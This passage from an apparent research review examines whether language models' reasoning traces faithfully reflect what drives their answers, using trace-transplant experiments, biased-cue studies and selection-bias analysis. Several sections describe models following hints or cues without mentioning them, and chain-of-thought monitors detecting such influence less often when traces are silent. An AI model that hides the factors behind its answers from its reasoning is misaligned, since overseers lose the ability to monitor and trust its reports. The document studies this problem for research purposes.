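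Having concluded that models don't use their traces reliably, Paul and colleagues built FRODO, a pair of small models that they trained to do better. One model writes the trace. They trained it to prefer correct traces to counterfactual and irrelevant ones with direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of preferred text relative to rejected text. The other model reads the question and the trace and gives the answer. Its training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. Here x is the question, r_w a correct trace that leads to the correct answer y_w, and r_l a counterfactual trace that leads to the wrong answer y_l:

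- The language model loss is −log P(y_w | x, r_w). It is small when the model gives the correct answer after the correct trace.
- The counterfactual loss is −log P(y_l | x, r_l). It is small when the model gives the wrong answer after the trace that argues for it.
- The margin-ranking loss compares the model's score for the correct answer after each trace. Its purpose is to make that score higher after the correct trace than after the counterfactual one, by a margin of 1.

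Paul and colleagues give the margin-ranking loss as max(0, IE + 1), where IE is the gap between the two scores. The loss would have to be max(0, 1 − IE) to widen the gap, so the plus sign is presumably a typo.

The counterfactual loss rewards the behaviour that the transplant test measures. A three-billion-parameter version of FRODO had an indirect effect of 39.9 points on StrategyQA, compared with 32.2 for a similar pair of models with ordinary training. Removing the counterfactual loss lowered the effect to 34.6, so about two thirds of the gain came from that loss. On QuaRel, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, removing it eliminated the whole gain. These figures show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence that the model uses its own reasoning. A model can learn to output whatever answer a contradictory trace supports and still need no trace on questions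 it can already answer.

Paul and colleagues also offer evidence that does not depend on altered traces. On four question sets, a FRODO pair with 770 million parameters per model was 4.7 to 5.7 points more accurate than the pair with ordinary training. FRODO also did better on StrategyQA after training on other sets, by 1.8 points in one case and 3.0 in another. These gains suggest that the answering model makes better use of correct traces, though better traces would have a similar effect. In another test, a separate model tried to predict FRODO's answers with and without seeing the trace. The trace improved its predictions more than the traces of rival methods did. This shows that the traces contain information about the answer, but so would a trace that justified an answer the model had already reached.

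Retests on newer models give reason for caution, because different tests of whether a model depends on its reasoning can disagree. Wang and colleagues applied FRODO to Qwen3-8B and tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. FRODO raised the share of answers that changed after a counterfactual trace from 90.4% to 98.6%, but lowered the share that changed when dots replaced the model's own trace from 47.0% to 7.4%. The first test suggests that Qwen3-8B came to depend on its reasoning almost completely, and the second suggests that it nearly stopped depending on it. On the same questions, FRODO raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that changed with dots from 13.6% to 48.0%. On StrategyQA, it lowered that share for all three models in the study.

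The two tests can disagree even without FRODO. On an easier science set, Llama-3.1-8B changed 96.2% of its answers after a counterfactual trace but only 4.2% when dots replaced its own trace. Wang and colleagues also train their own method on counterfactual traces, so its high score on this measure is weaker evidence, as FRODO's is. Their method also did well when they replaced the trace with dots or cut it short, which is better evidence.

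### Open traces about the wrong question

A model given a closed trace cannot reason further to correct it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, left their traces open, so the model had to continue from the inserted text but could abandon that line of reasoning at any time. They tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, and ran some experiments on two other model families. The 2,064 questions came from five sets in mathematics, science and programming.

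Yang and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, alter each question slightly so that its answer changed. One original question gives the values of a degree-5 polynomial at 2 to 7 and asks for its value at 8, which is 3/56. The altered version gives a degree-3 polynomial's values at 2 to 5 and asks for its value at 6, and the trace written for it ends with the answer 1/15. They checked 50 of the altered questions by hand and found that each differed from the original and had a different answer. The five models then wrote traces for the altered questions, and each original question received one at random. The model that wrote the trace was therefore usually not the one that received it, so the results combine the effect of altering the question with the effect of using another model's trace.

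They shuffled traces between questions, so a polynomial problem might come with reasoning about photosynthesis. They also used 15 handwritten passages of empty rambling, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions to the right question.

Yang and colleagues first tested whether the models could identify the bad traces by showing them a question and a trace and asking whether the trace solved that question or a different one. The larger models were nearly perfect on unrelated traces and somewhat worse on traces about slightly different questions. All the models did badly at spotting wrong solutions to the right question.

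Then they placed the same traces inside the models' own reasoning, and accuracy fell for every kind of trace. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Unrelated traces were among the most damaging, although the models had identified them easily. The two tasks are not quite comparable, because the identification prompt specified which fault to look for, while in the recovery task the model had to detect the fault as it wrote, without a hint.

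Yang and colleagues compared full traces with traces cut to 10%, 33% and 66% of their length. Traces about slightly different questions did much less harm at 10% than in full. A full trace usually ends with a boxed final answer, so the recipient can finish by repeating it, even though the trace is open. The first 10% contains little more than a restatement of the wrong question and the start of a solution.

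After a short unrelated trace, larger models did worse than smaller ones. When the insertion was the first tenth of the trace, the smallest R1-based model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. The other two families showed the same trend. It was weaker when the insertion was 33% or 66% of the trace, and size made little difference with full traces. This reverses the usual pattern, in which larger models solve more problems. The larger models in this study were also better at identifying the unrelated traces.

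Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after short unrelated traces. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the unrelated reasoning. In the other two, it returned to the right question and then made a mistake. The model re-examined its work at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked only the steps within the wrong problem, not whether it was solving the right one. The readings add to the accuracy score by showing that in most of these failures the model was working on the donor's question and was not merely confused. They cover only one model and one kind of trace.

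In 16 of the successes, the model realised during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it never mentioned this in the trace but solved the right question in its final response. The remaining five were lucky guesses. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts counterfactual reasoning into reasoning models, has a rule that would probably separate these cases. It counts a model as faithful only if its reasoning and answer form one unbroken line of argument and the insertion changes the position taken in the reasoning or the answer. The 16 successes could pass because the model stated its change of course, but the nine in which it switched questions without saying so probably would not.

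Yang and colleagues also tried to help the models by giving them a general instruction to watch for mistakes in earlier thoughts, but this changed accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding "But wait, let me think again." to the end of the inserted trace raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for wrong solutions and for full traces about slightly different questions, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy on those items.

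### Where the trace sits and whether the model reasons again

Newer models respond to instructions in much the same way. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to check the closed trace against the evidence and to follow the evidence if the two disagreed. It followed the trace in 73.6% of conflicts, against 72.2% without the instruction. When the researchers instead started a new round of reasoning and presented the old trace as notes that might be out of date, the model followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts. The new round roughly doubled the amount of text the model generated.

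The position of the trace mattered about as much. Li and colleagues compared the usual set-up, in which the trace sits in the model's own reasoning and the answer comes straight after it, with a separate request that put the same trace in the user's message, followed by the evidence, and had the model answer without new reasoning. In the separate request, the share of HotpotQA conflicts in which the answer matched the evidence rose from 24.0% to 78.0% for gpt-oss-20b, from 13.6% to 74.2% for Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model from 2026, and from 14.1% to 60.1% for Qwen3-14B.

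The order of the evidence and the trace accounts for much of this. When the separate request gave the evidence first and the trace last, the figure fell by 36.4 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31.3 for Qwen3-14B, but by only 7.2 for gpt-oss-20b. Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B seem to favour the most recent text. In a standard transplant the trace always comes after the question, so some of the apparent reliance on reasoning may be a preference for later text.

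The same experiment shows that a deletion test can reveal little about how models handle conflicts between the trace and the evidence. Li and colleagues removed the trace from the cases in which it agreed with the evidence. With only the relevant paragraphs present, this lowered the models' accuracy on HotpotQA by between 3.7 and 8.3 points, and the drop differed by at most 4.7 points between the two set-ups. By that measure, the models used their traces about equally in both, but when the trace and the evidence conflicted, which one the models usually followed depended on the set-up.

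Larger models did slightly better here, unlike in the experiments with short unrelated traces. On the pairs where all four sizes of Qwen3 could be compared, the share of answers that followed the evidence rose from 8.7% at 4 billion parameters to 21.4% at 32 billion. The two trends don't contradict each other, because these traces, unlike the short ones, were closed, complete and about the right question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the study, followed the evidence in 58.4% of conflicts. Li and colleagues could test it only with the separate request, so they did not measure how it treats a trace inside its own reasoning.

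These models relied mostly on a trace's conclusion. For two sizes of Qwen3, the last line of the trace alone gave accuracy within 2.0 points of the whole trace. In a separate test on the four Qwen3 sizes, Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. The models gave that title as their answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, even though they had the full evidence. Answer leakage may therefore explain much of the trace-following on such questions.

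### Removing the question

The most extreme way to mismatch a question and a trace is to remove the question. If a model can still continue the reasoning and answer correctly, the trace already contains whatever the model needed from the question.

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, tried this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They let it reason normally until it first reached an answer, then deleted the question from the prompt and let it continue. They were studying why such models keep checking long after finding an answer, and suspected that the question keeps reviving the model's first guess. The text after the first answer became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy dropped by about half a point on two easy letter-counting tasks and rose on three harder sets.

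Accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 63.3% to 66.7% for the 2024 papers and from 36.7% to 46.7% for 2025, but each year has only 30 problems, so the gains are one problem and three. Dang and colleagues found that the gains came largely from cases in which the model had previously got stuck repeating itself. The trace was also the model's own, usually restated the question, and already contained an answer. The experiment shows that the model no longer needed the question at that stage, but not how a model would answer if the question and the trace disagreed.

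Experimenters can also delete the question later, just before the model answers. Wang and colleagues compared this with masking, which leaves the question in the context but stops the answer tokens from drawing on it directly. On two sets of science questions, deletion lowered accuracy by about one point or less compared with masking. A language model computes each token's internal state from all the text before it, so under masking the states of the trace tokens can still carry information about the question that the words of the trace do not. After deletion, the model has to recompute those states from the trace alone.

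Masking can also work the other way round, by hiding the trace so that the answer can draw directly only on the question. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, did this on science questions with a hint in the prompt and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter R1-based model did so 54.3% of the time. They therefore expected a larger shift in Qwen3-8B, but found a smaller one, and concluded that the measure is an unreliable guide to which model is more faithful. But whether a model acknowledges a hint is a separate question from whether its answer relies on the trace, so the mismatch may reflect a real difference between the models and not a fault in the measure.

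## Reasoning written under a biased prompt

A cue in the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its trace. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. Models then chose that letter more often but rarely mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and the researchers concluded that such explanations are systematically unfaithful.

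Reasoning models now mention cues more often, at least in their traces. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added false cues to medical questions and had another model check whether each output mentioned them. R1-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek's R1, gave the false answer in 1,779 runs, and its trace left out the cue in 208 of them (12%). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the false answer in 1,401 runs, and its trace left out the cue in 29 of them (2%). In the runs with false answers, final responses left out the cue far more often than traces did, 42% of the time for R1-14B and 62% for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.4's final responses left it out 64% of the time, and OpenAI withholds that model's traces.

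A trace that never mentions the cue, here called a silent trace, doesn't show how the cue affected the answer. The cue may have acted on the answer directly, regardless of the trace. It may have settled the answer at the start, and the model then wrote reasoning to fit. Or it may have changed the reasoning, which then led to a different answer. A disclosure test scores all three cases the same.

### Transplant resampling

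Macar and colleagues devised a procedure, transplant resampling, to find out how much of the cue's influence a silent trace carries. They ran it on R1-14B with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions:

1. Ask each question 100 times as it stands and 100 times with a cue that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
2. Keep the questions on which the cue raises the share of B answers by at least 10 percentage points. This left 40.
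3. For each question, choose by hand one trace that ended in B and never mentioned the cue.
4. Copy the first sentence of that trace into the model's reasoning under the same question without the cue. Let the model continue from there 100 times and record its answers.
5. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

The result for each question is a curve,

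f(i) = P(answer is B | question without the cue, sentences 1 to i of the trace),

which starts near the model's usual rate of answering B. As in any transplant to a cue-free prompt, a rise in the curve must come from the copied sentences. The trace stays open throughout.

The share of B answers usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues copied more of the trace, without a jump at any one sentence. The recipient mostly didn't backtrack when it continued from the copied reasoning, which suggests that the copied sentences contained no glaring errors. Across all the traces Macar and colleagues collected, the word "Wait", which often marks a point where a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a cue.

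### When the trace mentions a cue that is gone

The procedure needs silent traces because a trace that mentions the professor reintroduces the cue. If the copied text includes "the professor thinks it's B", the recipient may follow that opinion as the donor did, and the rise in B answers would then measure the effect of the cue rather than the reasoning. The recipient may instead treat the mention as a mistake, since its own question has no professor in it, and discard the surrounding reasoning. These effects push the answer in opposite directions, and the experiment can't separate them because it measures only their sum.

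Researchers screen out such traces in several ways, all imperfect. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a filter that rejects traces containing phrases such as "hint", "suggested answer" or "the user". The study then removed the hint from the context and examined the model's internal states when it was given only the question and the trace. A phrase list catches a remark like "I think the answer is C", but it can miss a paraphrase.

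A phrase list works less well when the cue is a medical claim, because sound reasoning about the same illness uses the same words. Linzmayer and Elhadad therefore used GPT-4.1 as a judge, and a person checked 100 of its verdicts. The judge had marked 35 of those texts as not mentioning the cue, and the person agreed on all 35. The judge in Zaman and Srivastava's study was much less accurate. It flagged only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint, and 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

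Screening also narrows what the experiment can show, because most traces that these models write under a cue now mention the cue. In the medical study, results from silent traces apply to only 12% of R1-14B's false answers and a smaller share of gpt-oss-120b's.

### Nudged reasoning

Macar and colleagues call silent traces "nudged reasoning". While it reasons, a model makes many small decisions, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to recheck a step. The cue biases each decision slightly, and the effects add up.

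Small biases in individual reasoning steps can add up to a large bias in the answer. Suppose a model makes 11 independent choices as it reasons, each equally likely to favour B or another answer, and gives the answer favoured by more of them. It answers B half the time. If a cue raises the chance of favouring B from 50% to 60% at every choice, the model answers B 75% of the time. With 101 choices, it would do so about 98% of the time. No individual step would look suspicious, since each was already likely without the cue.

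The rival account is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the cue fixes the answer early and the model writes a justification for it. A rationalising trace could also produce the gradual curve, because an argument written to defend a conclusion becomes more persuasive as a reader gets further into it. Macar and colleagues also point out that cues like these fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, but a cue could fail on most questions and still fix the answer at once on the rest.

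*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tests probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether it will end up agreeing with a user's suggestion. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the probes were right 55% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the sentence at which the model committed to an answer, they were right 73% to 78% of the time. The paper concludes that the pull towards the user's view builds up during the reasoning. That fits the nudging account, but the probes already beat chance at the start, by 18 points in one of the four models, so some of the pull was there before the model wrote anything.

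Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, examined whether a model needs its trace to reach its answer. The Qwen3 models they tested did not need it on multiple-choice questions with a hint, and chose the hinted option more often when they answered at once than when they reasoned first. The trace could therefore be a rationalisation in any experiment of this type, including the one with the professor.

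To rule out the possibility that the traces only justified answers the model already had, Bürger and colleagues turned to harder tasks and kept only cases in which the model would give the answer less than 1% of the time without reasoning. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's records. They deleted one item at a time from the records and ran the model again. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, yet the traces almost never used either as a reason. The model could not have settled on these diagnoses before it reasoned, so its traces were not after-the-fact justifications.

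They then ran a transplant in the opposite direction from Macar's. They took traces that the model had written without the item, put the item back into the prompt, kept the trace fixed, and recorded the model's answer at the point where it had first settled on one. The item's direct effect, measured this way, was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence depended on the model writing its reasoning with the item in view. This is the best evidence so far that an unmentioned part of the prompt can affect the answer by changing the reasoning. However, a patient's sex is legitimate medical evidence, and a model may use it differently from a misleading cue such as a professor's opinion.

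### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

Linzmayer and Elhadad applied transplant resampling to medical questions with two kinds of false cue, both for the same wrong option. One was fabricated evidence, such as a false claim about which ducts drain part of the liver. The other simply asserted that the option was correct. Across 8,627 questions, R1-14B chose that option in 12% of runs without a cue, 63% with the fabricated evidence and 73% with the assertion.

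They ran the transplants on R1-14B, using 40 silent traces that had ended in the false answer, 20 for each type of cue. Each trace came from a different question on which the cue had raised the rate of false answers by more than 20 points. Because the traces were long, they cut each one only after every fourth sentence. They sampled 30 continuations from each cut, 28,870 in all.

They also ran the reverse experiment on 40 other silent traces, in which the model had seen the cue and resisted it. They put these traces back under the prompt that contained the cue, so the curve starts high and falls as more of the trace is included. Position runs from 0 (before the trace) to 1 (its end), and the figures are medians over traces.

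| | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| **Traces that reached the false answer, cue removed** | | |
| Position where false answers reach 50% | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Average share of false answers along the trace | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| **Traces that resisted, cue present** | | |
| Position where false answers fall to 50% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Average share of false answers along the trace | 0.37 | 0.56 |
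| Share of false answers at the end of the trace | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Linzmayer and Elhadad interpret the results as a sign that fabricated evidence shapes the reasoning early, while an assertion has its influence close to the conclusion. This is plausible, since the model can reason from a false claim but not from a bare letter. Their rule for silence may also contribute to the results. The judge counted a sentence as mentioning the evidence only if it restated the claim, not if it drew a consequence from it. A silent trace could therefore contain the effects of the fabricated claim from its first few sentences, and pass them to a recipient that had never seen the claim.

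The last row of the table concerns the direct route. Even after a complete trace in which the model had reasoned to another answer, an assertion in the prompt led it to choose the false option 28% of the time. The assertion evidently had some influence that the reasoning didn't remove, though the trace was open and the model could have written more before answering.

It is less clear that the assertion contributed to the late rise in the first experiment. A model working through a difficult case may commit to an answer only near the end, with or without a cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not compare these traces with traces written without a cue, and they say they cannot distinguish an assertion's late influence from ordinary late commitment.

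### Traces chosen for their answers

The missing comparison affects more than the timing, because both studies selected traces for ending in the cued answer. A trace that ends in B will tend to lead a reader to B regardless of what caused the model to write it, and a trace whose last line states B will do so almost every time.

Suppose that 10% of the traces a model writes without a cue argue for B. The model answers B 90% of the time after a trace that argues for B, and 5% of the time after any other trace. One cue raises the share of traces that argue for B to 30%, and another has no effect. The experimenter moves traces written under each cue to the cue-free prompt.

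| | Effective cue | Useless cue |
|---|---|---|
| B answers after the model's usual traces | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| B answers after all traces written under the cue | 30.5% | 13.5% |
| Indirect effect of the cue | 17 points | 0 |
| B answers after only the traces that argue for B | 90% | 90% |
| Apparent effect from those traces | 76.5 points | 76.5 points |

The selected traces give the same large effect for a cue that works and a cue that does nothing. The general rule is a short formula. Let s(r) be the chance that the experimenter keeps trace r, and e(r) the share of B answers after it. Then

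average of e over the kept traces − average of e over all traces = Cov(s, e) / E[s].

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives a bias of this form for studies that keep only the traces with correct answers. The bias disappears if the reason for keeping a trace is unrelated to the trace's effect. In a cue transplant the two are almost the same, because the experimenter keeps traces that led to B and then measures how often they lead to B.

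Macar and colleagues guarded against useless cues by requiring the cue to raise the share of B answers by at least 10 points. That shows that the cue matters on the question, but not that it had any part in the trace they picked. Suppose it raises the share of B answers from 40% to 50%. Up to four in five of the runs that end in B might then have done so anyway. Epidemiologists call the remaining fifth the excess fraction, and Bürger and colleagues use it as the minimum share of answers that a cue must have influenced:

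excess fraction = (rate with the cue − rate without it) / rate with the cue

If the cue raises the rate of answer B from 5% to 50%, it influenced at least 90% of the runs ending in B. The true share may be higher, since the cue may also influence runs that would have reached B without it. But Bürger and colleagues stress that such experiments can't establish whether the cue influenced any particular run, so they draw conclusions only about whole sets of traces.

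Choosing silent traces probably makes matters worse, because a model has less reason to mention a cue that played no part in its run. Silent traces are therefore likely to include more than their share of ordinary mistakes. The medical study's disclosure test covered 2,306 runs of R1-14B with a false cue, and 208 of them (9%) gave the false answer without mentioning the cue. On the full set of questions, R1-14B gave that answer in 12% of runs with no cue, so ordinary error could in principle account for all the silent traces. The 40 traces that Linzmayer and Elhadad transplanted came from questions on which the cue had a clear effect, so many of them probably do reflect it, but the experiment can't show which.

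Choosing questions based on noisy estimates adds a smaller bias. Linzmayer and Elhadad estimated the effect of each cue from ten runs with it and ten without. If a model gives the false answer 30% of the time in both conditions, about one question in nine will show a gap of more than 20 points by chance. Bürger and colleagues avoided this problem by using one batch of 1,000 runs to choose their cases and a separate batch of 1,000 to measure them.

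Some of the evidence for nudging doesn't depend on selecting traces by their answer. Macar and colleagues measured the 30% drop in "Wait" across all the traces they collected on these questions. The drop shows that a cue changes how the model reasons, but not that this change alters the answer.

The same paper reports a study of hiring decisions that also kept traces of every outcome. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, varying only the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. They used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, and generated 500 traces for each résumé and name. They then grouped the sentences by meaning and tested which groups changed the decision. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified, for example, made an interview less likely. In a regression, the sentences that appeared in the trace accounted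 for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between a Black woman's name and a White man's. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This is weaker causal evidence than a transplant provides, because it rests on how sentences and decisions vary together. But the method avoids choosing traces by their outcome, and the study also found that a feature of the prompt works largely through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

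### The control that is missing

To separate the effect of the cue from the effect of choosing traces that end in B, an experimenter needs traces that end in B without any cue. The experimenter runs each question without the cue until the model has given the wrong answer B several times, keeps those traces, cuts them at the same points as the cued traces and places them under the same cue-free question. The number of runs needed depends on how often the model makes that mistake unaided. At R1-14B's rate of 12%, 20 such traces would take about 170 runs. Macar and colleagues report no such control, and Linzmayer and Elhadad list it as future work.

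If the two curves coincide, the original curve has the shape that R1-14B's traces usually have when they reach a wrong answer. This would be compatible with the nudging account. Macar and colleagues suggest that a cue makes ordinary steps more likely, so it would change how often the model writes traces that end in B, but those traces should look much the same with and without it. If the cued traces lead to B earlier than the cue-free ones, the cue has biased the early steps more than ordinary error does. If they lead to B later, or less often, the text supports B less than an ordinary mistake would, and the cue in the original prompt must have made up the difference. Rationalisation, or a direct effect of the cue on the answer, would produce this pattern.

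The control compares traces but doesn't measure how much of the cue's effect passes through them. Measuring that requires transplanting a random sample of all the traces written under the cue, including those that resisted it, and comparing the resulting answers with the model's usual ones. Macar and colleagues already had 100 runs with the cue for each question, so they would only have needed to sample more answers. Traces that mention the cue belong in the sample too, since the model also writes those under the cue. Reporting the average effect with and without them would show how much of it comes from repeating the cue.

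### Is leaving out the cue unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about how to judge the faithfulness of a trace that doesn't mention the cue, even when they agree that the cue changed the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which Barez and colleagues first posted in 2025, lists completeness as one criterion for a faithful explanation. On this view, a trace that omits a cue that decided the answer is unfaithful, even if every statement in it is true. It may also be unfaithful for a second reason if its steps had no bearing on the conclusion.

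In a paper written in reply, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model's computation is spread over too many parts of a large network for any sequence of sentences to report all of it. An explanation has to leave things out, so an omission shows that the trace is incomplete, not that it misrepresents the reasoning it describes. The final version, published at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026, acknowledges that not all traces are faithful, but argues that missing hint words don't prove a trace unfaithful.

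Their main causal evidence comes from transplants with closed traces, which measure a hint's direct and indirect effects. They gave small models hints in three forms: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. With the professor's opinion, traces that never mentioned the hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer in every model and on every question set, so part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. The direct effect was often about as large as this indirect effect. For the answer key, which a model can copy without reasoning, the direct effect was mostly larger than the indirect one, and for the black squares it was mostly smaller.

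The larger Qwen-3-32B was an exception. When the hint was an answer key, the traces it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely after the hint was removed.

Selecting by outcome is less damaging here than in the other two studies. Zaman and Srivastava's main tests used greedy decoding, so the hinted trace can differ from the ordinary one only because of the hint. But adding any sentence to the prompt can change a model's reasoning. A control with an irrelevant remark about the professor would show how much of the effect depends on the professor's choice of answer.

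They also take one model's nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 traces as a sign that it was using the hint all along and merely lacked the room to say so. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trace independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The result would be the same if the model used the hint differently each time and reported it only occasionally.

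Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance would make the rate climb for every type of hint, but it stayed nearly flat for the answer key and the black squares. A low rate per trace would also produce a nearly flat line, since something with a 0.5% chance of appearing in each trace has only about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in 16 traces. In any case, someone monitoring a model usually has only one trace to read.

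Transplants can settle part of this dispute. Barez and colleagues also require the conclusion to depend on the reasoning, and experimenters can test that by moving the trace to another prompt. If the indirect effect is large, the trace meets this requirement even if it never mentions the cue. Transplants can't test completeness, and whether an incomplete trace counts as unfaithful is mostly a question of definition.

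Several researchers treat the omission as a fault, whatever they call it. Jia and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model learned to follow the hints, including the wrong ones, but seldom mentioned them. The researchers call this a completeness failure. They tried four training methods to fix it, and all four made the model mention the hints substantially more often. Bürger and colleagues accept that a trace can't describe everything, and ask only that it mention the key factors behind the answer.

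A monitor has more trouble detecting a cue's influence when the trace doesn't mention the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad asked a smaller model to rate how likely it was that something other than the medical evidence had influenced an answer. This monitor rated a run with a false answer above a run without any cue 78% of the time when R1-14B's trace mentioned the cue, and 59% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would achieve 50%.

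## Reasoning written by a different model

Using another model as the donor avoids the mismatch between question and trace that occurs when the trace comes from an altered question, but it introduces the differences between the two models. A stronger donor may find a step that the recipient would have missed, or know a fact that the recipient never learned. Some donors state a tentative answer early and check it at length, while others state an answer only at the end. The recipient may also react to the unfamiliar style, since models predict other models' text less confidently than their own. Any of these differences could explain a change in the recipient's answer.

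Researchers can partly separate the influence of the text from that of the recipient's own abilities by giving traces from several donor models to several recipient models. If one donor's traces have a similar effect on every recipient, that effect probably comes from the text. If the effect varies between recipients, their own abilities matter too.

### Five models and a hundred medical calculations

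Pal and colleagues exchanged traces among five reasoning models on 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench. In each question, the model must calculate a clinical value from notes on a patient. The smallest model was Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B (Nemotron-1.5B), and the largest were QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The traces were closed, and o4-mini had removed the final answers.

Pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time at baseline and up to 66% of the time when they shared a trace. Sharing a trace therefore made different models agree more often than a single model usually did when it reasoned about the same question again, since its answers matched only 20% to about 50% of the time.

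Many of these agreements were on wrong answers. Pal and colleagues show this directly, and their accuracy figures also give a minimum for how often it happened. Average accuracy was at most 41% in every condition, and two models can't both be right more often than they are right on average. At 66% agreement, they must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer in at least 25% of all comparisons.

Agreement can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Pal and colleagues further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical calculations with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The five recipients that read its traces agreed on 11% of answers before this training and 39% after it, while their accuracy went from 30% to 29%.

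Comparing one weak and one strong model shows how the donor and the recipient each contribute. The cells give accuracy on the medical questions, after traces with the answers removed:

| | Trace by Nemotron-1.5B | Trace by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer by Nemotron-1.5B** | 14% | 34% |
| **Answer by QwQ-32B** | 30% | 38% |

Replacing the small model with the large one as both donor and recipient raises accuracy by 24 points. Replacing only the donor raises it by 20, and replacing only the recipient by 16. The separate gains add up to more than 24 because a good trace makes up for a weak recipient, and a good recipient partly makes up for a weak trace. As with questions and traces, no single figure gives the share of the gain that passes through the written reasoning.

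Traces from weak donors hurt gpt-oss-20b the most. It answered 45% of the questions correctly after an empty trace and 43% after its own, so its own reasoning did not raise its average score. It scored 24% after Nemotron-1.5B's traces and 26% after OpenThinker-7B's. Evidently, a model that does as well without a trace can still lose almost half its correct answers when given a bad one. The study used only 100 questions, so gaps of three or four points mean little, but this drop is far larger.

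Pal and colleagues also ran the experiment with the answers left in, and the comparison shows which recipients copied them. With three of the stronger donors, deleting the answers lowered Nemotron-1.5B's score by 7 to 13 points. It changed the other recipients' scores by at most six points in either direction. Those models could presumably do the last step themselves, since a calculation without its final line still contains the numbers to combine. When the donor was weak, deleting its answers could help the recipient. QwQ-32B scored 22% with Nemotron-1.5B's full traces and 30% with the edited ones, still below the 36% it scored with no trace. Part of the harm therefore came from wrong answers that QwQ-32B copied, and part from the faulty steps before them.

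### When the answer appears in the trace

Cheng and colleagues left the answer in the trace, rather than deleting it to prevent copying, and looked for the point at which the recipient began to succeed. Their donors were gpt-oss-20b and two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The recipients were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM3-3B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. With their own reasoning, the donors solved 70% to 84% of 90 AIME problems, and the recipients solved 16% to 46%.

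The researchers cut each donor trace into ten parts of roughly equal length, without splitting sentences. They gave each recipient model the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. With a closed trace the recipient answered five times, and with an open trace it wrote five continuations. The most common answer in each set of five counted as the model's answer.

When given complete traces, the recipients were nearly as accurate as the donors. The gap averaged 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and what each resident owns. Results from partial traces show that the recipients reached this accuracy in different ways. Someone who tested only complete traces might miss this and conclude that the donors' reasoning transfers almost perfectly on all three benchmarks.

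| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed trace: first correct answer came before the trace stated the full answer | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| Open trace: first correct answer came before the trace stated the full answer | 88.1% | not reported | 77.1% |
| Closed trace: share of the solution already stated at the first correct answer | | | 82.8% |
| Open trace: share of the solution already stated at the first correct answer | | | 37.7% |

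With closed traces on AIME, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. The four recipient models also improved almost together, although their own abilities differ widely. This is what one would expect if they were copying the answer from the trace. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and few models can produce the right one from an incomplete derivation without writing more.

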